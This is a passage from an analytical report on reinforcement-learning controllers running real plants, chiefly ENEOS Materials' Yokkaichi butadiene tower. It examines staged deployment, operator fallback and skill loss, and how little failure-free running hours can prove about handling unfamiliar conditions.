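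The system's current status is unclear. Data Centre Magazine (2026) describes it in the present tense but repeats the 2016 results. Google's *Driving sustainable innovation for society* gives an average PUE of 1.09 across the company's data centres in 2025 and does not mention AI control of cooling. A low PUE can't establish the system's status, because building design, climate and equipment also affect PUE. For the industry as a whole, *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) judges that deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, is still at an early stage in production-scale data centres.

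### A tower that operators adjusted every 15 minutes

ENEOS Materials' plant at Yokkaichi makes butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, by separating it from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature. In one tower, the liquid level has to stay steady to maintain product quality. Operators also aim to heat the tower with as much waste heat, and as little fresh steam, as possible. Rain, snow and changes in air temperature kept disturbing the tower. Conventional automatic control had not achieved both aims, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes.

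Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a 2026 article produced with support from the control-system supplier Yokogawa, quotes Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials. Sakura says the company looked for a process that needed frequent operator actions, and did not want to replace conventional control where it already worked. ENEOS Materials and Yokogawa then went through four stages:

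1. Simulator training. Engineers built a dynamic model of the tower and trained a reinforcement-learning controller on it.
2. Engineering review. They examined the controller's actions, safety and likely energy savings. If an action was hard to explain or the saving was unclear, they went back to training.
3. Human review. For six months, operators read the controller's recommendations and typed the settings they accepted into the control system.
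4. Direct control. The controller moved the valves itself, within rule-based limits. The existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could stop the AI and go back to conventional operation.

In the engineering review described in Yokogawa (2022), the team checked the controller against past operating data, including what it did when problems had occurred. They also ran it on live data and asked whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. Before direct control began, they planned how staff would respond if the AI malfunctioned.

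The human review was a temporary test that lasted six months. If operators entered settings as often as they had adjusted the valves, they made about 17,500 entries in that time. Sakura says the long test reduced the risk and helped operators understand and trust the model. As with Google, the published accounts don't give the number of recommendations that operators refused. A fall in the refusal rate from, say, 10% to almost zero could mean that the model had improved, that operators had learned why it was right, or that they had stopped checking.

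The direct-control trial ran for 840 hours, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, when JSR Corporation still owned the plant. Staff never took over manually, and no product fell outside specification. Yokogawa and JSR said that "basically, no human intervention was required".

In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the production team says that operators phoned several times during the 35 days to ask if they could stop the AI, because they were nervous about it moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. Since there was no manual takeover, the AI evidently stayed on each time. An unusual valve movement could be a clever way to save steam or the first sign of a malfunction, and the operators could not easily tell which. Google's operators in Iowa had the same difficulty. The surprising action turned out well in both cases, but companies are more likely to report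 such cases than ones that ended badly.

The calls also show a weakness in human supervision, because at least some operators felt they needed permission to stop the controller, even though they could stop it themselves. A short phone call may do no harm on a tower that operators used to adjust every 15 minutes, but a plant with a faster process would have to make clear beforehand that nobody needs permission to switch the AI off.

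After the trial and a maintenance shutdown, the AI ran for about another year. Yokogawa (2023) reports that it kept the liquid level steady through changes of about 40 °C in outdoor temperature and used 40% less steam than manual control. The 40% refers to the steam operators had used to maintain the liquid level, which may not be all the steam the tower consumed. ENEOS Materials formally adopted the controller in March 2023. In December 2025, a Yokogawa consultant said in Chemical Processing's *How Close Is the Chemical Industry to True Autonomy?* that the controller was still in use, and Sakura said in 2026 that it had run for more than four years without model-related problems.

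Yokogawa says that the same model could stay in use after engineers modified the plant during the shutdown. Changes to a plant are a common source of unfamiliar conditions, so this would be valuable evidence if the company had said what the modifications were. Yokogawa weakens the claim in a later case study, where it says that a new and more stable version of the model went into service in April 2022, after the shutdown. The old model may well have coped with the changes, but the plant did not rely on it for long.

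### When the fallback is a person

A member of the production team says that if things go wrong, they can stop the AI and return to normal operation. That fallback depends on an operator's skill in moving the two valves manually, as was normal before the AI arrived. The plant had already tried to automate the valves by conventional means and failed.

Adjusting the valves by hand every 15 minutes would give operators about 35,000 chances to practice a year, shared among the shifts. Over four years of AI control, they have missed up to 140,000. Bainbridge's argument about lost skill applies more clearly at ENEOS Materials than at Google, where conventional rules could take over the cooling. ENEOS Materials can reduce the problem with regular drills. The team also plans to return to an earlier version of the AI if a new one performs poorly, but the earlier version may fail in the same unfamiliar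 conditions.

The team says that people can gain know-how by watching the AI's valve movements, and Google's operators said something similar about the recommendations they received. That is a real benefit, but someone who has watched a controller make a well-timed move may not be able to make it themselves during an upset.

In 2022, Yokogawa and JSR wrote that in real plants "there are still many situations where veteran operators must step in". Their example was a sudden change in air temperature caused by rain, when operators have to halt automatic control and change its settings. They presented this as a problem for AI to solve, and the tower's controller did take over one such task. But it controls only two valves on one tower, so it provides little evidence about the other situations.

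### What quiet hours can prove

The 3/n rule also works for hours of running without a failure, and it follows from a short calculation. If failures occur at random at a constant rate of r per hour, the chance of seeing none in n hours is:

chance of no failures = e^(−r × n)

The 95% limit is the rate r at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring. At that rate, r × n is about 3, so r is about 3/n.

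| Record without a failure | Hours | Failure rate, with 95% confidence, is no worse than |
|---|---|---|
| ENEOS Materials' 35-day trial | 840 | One in 280 hours (12 days) |
| Four years of continuous running | 35,000 | One in 11,700 hours (16 months) |
| Enough to reach the edge of SIL 1 | 300,000 | One in 100,000 hours (11 years) |

One controller would need to run for 34 years without a failure to reach SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity band. The four-year record is less than an eighth of that. Ten identical towers could together reach SIL 1 in under three and a half years, if their failures were independent and engineers did not change the model.

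This does not mean that the tower is unsafe, because ENEOS Materials did not make its AI a safety function. In Sakura's words, "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". The calculation shows why the company needed the other barriers, since the AI's record could not have justified removing them.

Even the figure for four years is too favourable, because the plant ran for fewer hours than that when stops for regular maintenance are excluded. The 840-hour trial also used an earlier version of the model, and the team was working on another new version when Yokogawa interviewed them. If the present version had been running for only one year, its record would support a claim of no better than one failure in 2,900 hours. "No model-related problems" is also the company's own judgement, and it might leave out a near miss that an interlock or an alert operator stopped.

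The more serious difficulty is that most of those hours were ordinary. If two unfamiliar situations arise at a plant each year, as assumed for the example tank, a 35-day trial has an 83% chance of including none. A controller that mishandled every unfamiliar situation would therefore probably finish the trial with a perfect record.

About eight such situations would occur in four years. Even if the controller handled all eight well, its true failure rate could be as high as 31%. An event that occurs once in ten years on average has a two-in-three chance of not occurring at all in four years. Seasonal weather and daily changes in the feed are useful tests of a controller, but they recur often, and engineers can include them in the simulator.

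Yokogawa defines its autonomous control AI as able to handle, "to a certain extent", situations it has not encountered before. To support that with plant data, a company would have to count how often readings or proposed actions fell outside the experience base and report what the controller did each time. It could also count how often the rule-based limits altered or blocked an action. Ten well-described novel events would be better evidence of this ability than another year of routine operation.

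### Later deployments at refineries and a gas plant

The refining company ENEOS Corporation uses a different system at its Kawasaki refinery, developed with the AI company Preferred Networks. The system began running a butadiene extraction unit continuously in January 2023, according to Preferred Networks (2023). A year later the companies extended the approach to a unit that distils crude oil. The AI there monitors 24 key quantities, uses as many as 930 sensors and adjusts 13 valves at once, according to ENEOS (2024). ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes both units as in regular operation.

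The crude unit is a harder test than the tower because each switch from one crude oil to another upsets the process. ENEOS reports that the AI kept a key value close to its target during these changes, and that it was more stable and efficient than manual operation. But crude switches are planned, and operators know them well. The company does not say whether the AI stays in control for a crude it has never processed, which would be a better test of how it handles unfamiliar conditions.

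Saudi Aramco's Fadhili gas plant goes further by having several AI agents jointly control one process, the removal of acid gases from natural gas with a liquid called an amine. Yokogawa (2025), which supplied the agents, trained them on a simulator, evaluated them and introduced them in three phases. Early results show 10% to 15% less amine and steam use, about 5% less electricity use and a "significant decrease" in manual intervention by operators.

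A decrease means operators probably still intervene. Yokogawa gives no numbers or reasons, but says a detailed evaluation is under way. If the evaluation records what was unusual at each intervention, what the agents were doing and whether the operator's action helped, it could provide some of the evidence missing from the ENEOS Materials record.

In the Sequoia Capital interview, Gao says that the drug company Merck has used AI from Gao's company, Phaidra, for more than two years to control cooling at a vaccine factory in Pennsylvania. The AI cut energy use by 16% in a first trial at one of the site's chiller plants. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites a 2025 study in which a controller trained by offline reinforcement learning achieved energy savings of 14% to 21% in a working data centre. These results show that such controllers can save energy in service,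 but they do not include accounts from the plants' operators.

There is at least some record of a fallback taking over from BCOOLER and from Liveline's car-parts controllers. In both cases the trouble was mild, and the conventional controller could already do the job.

Other chemical companies are also moving from advice to action. In Chemical Processing's *What Does It Take to Deploy Autonomous Control in a Chemical Plant?*, a manager at the German manufacturer Evonik says that new functions will start by observing and advising, then move to direct action within defined safety boundaries. In a survey by Schneider Electric, which sells automation, 400 energy and chemical executives put their organisations at 3.52 on average, on a scale where 5 is full autonomy. A plant could reach level 3 or 4 without being able to deal with anything its engineers had not foreseen. Chemical Processing explains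 that level 3 means recognising defined abnormal conditions and correcting them within programmed limits, and the example for level 4 is switching to a standby pump when one fails.

### Which decisions moved to the controller

| Decision | Google's cooling in 2018 | ENEOS Materials' tower |
|---|---|---|
| Routine settings | The controller, every five minutes | The controller, moving two valves |
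| Limits on those settings | Operators, whose limits the software enforces | Engineers, through fixed rules |
| When to stop the controller | Operators, or automatic failover | Operators |
| What to do after stopping it | Conventional rules | Operators, with conventional control |

The decisions handed to controllers were frequent and fairly small, and staff could soon see the results. Reviewing such decisions takes a lot of staff time. It also prevents little harm, because limits and interlocks contain a poor choice and the controller can correct it within minutes. People still decide what the controller may do, whether it should be running and what it should aim for. At ENEOS Materials, for example, the team wants to keep the level within 2% of its target instead of 5%.

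The two developers used AI at different levels of the control system. Gao says that AI should choose high-level settings, and calls controlling how fast a valve opens a terrible use for it. Gao estimates that fixed rules are fine for about 90% of a cooling system. At Yokkaichi, the AI moves the valves directly because conventional control could not do that task. Both choices fit Sakura's advice to use AI where simpler methods are not good enough.

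Neither company describes a controller that detects an unfamiliar decision and hands it to an operator. Google's program discards low-confidence actions and looks for alternatives, and the system switches to a neutral state if a limit is broken. At ENEOS Materials, the operators have to notice that something is wrong and stop the AI themselves. At both sites, people reviewed every recommendation at first, then stopped reviewing them. Their experience is a good argument against making operators approve routine settings indefinitely, but it doesn't show how well operators would do if a controller handed them decisions only a few times a year.
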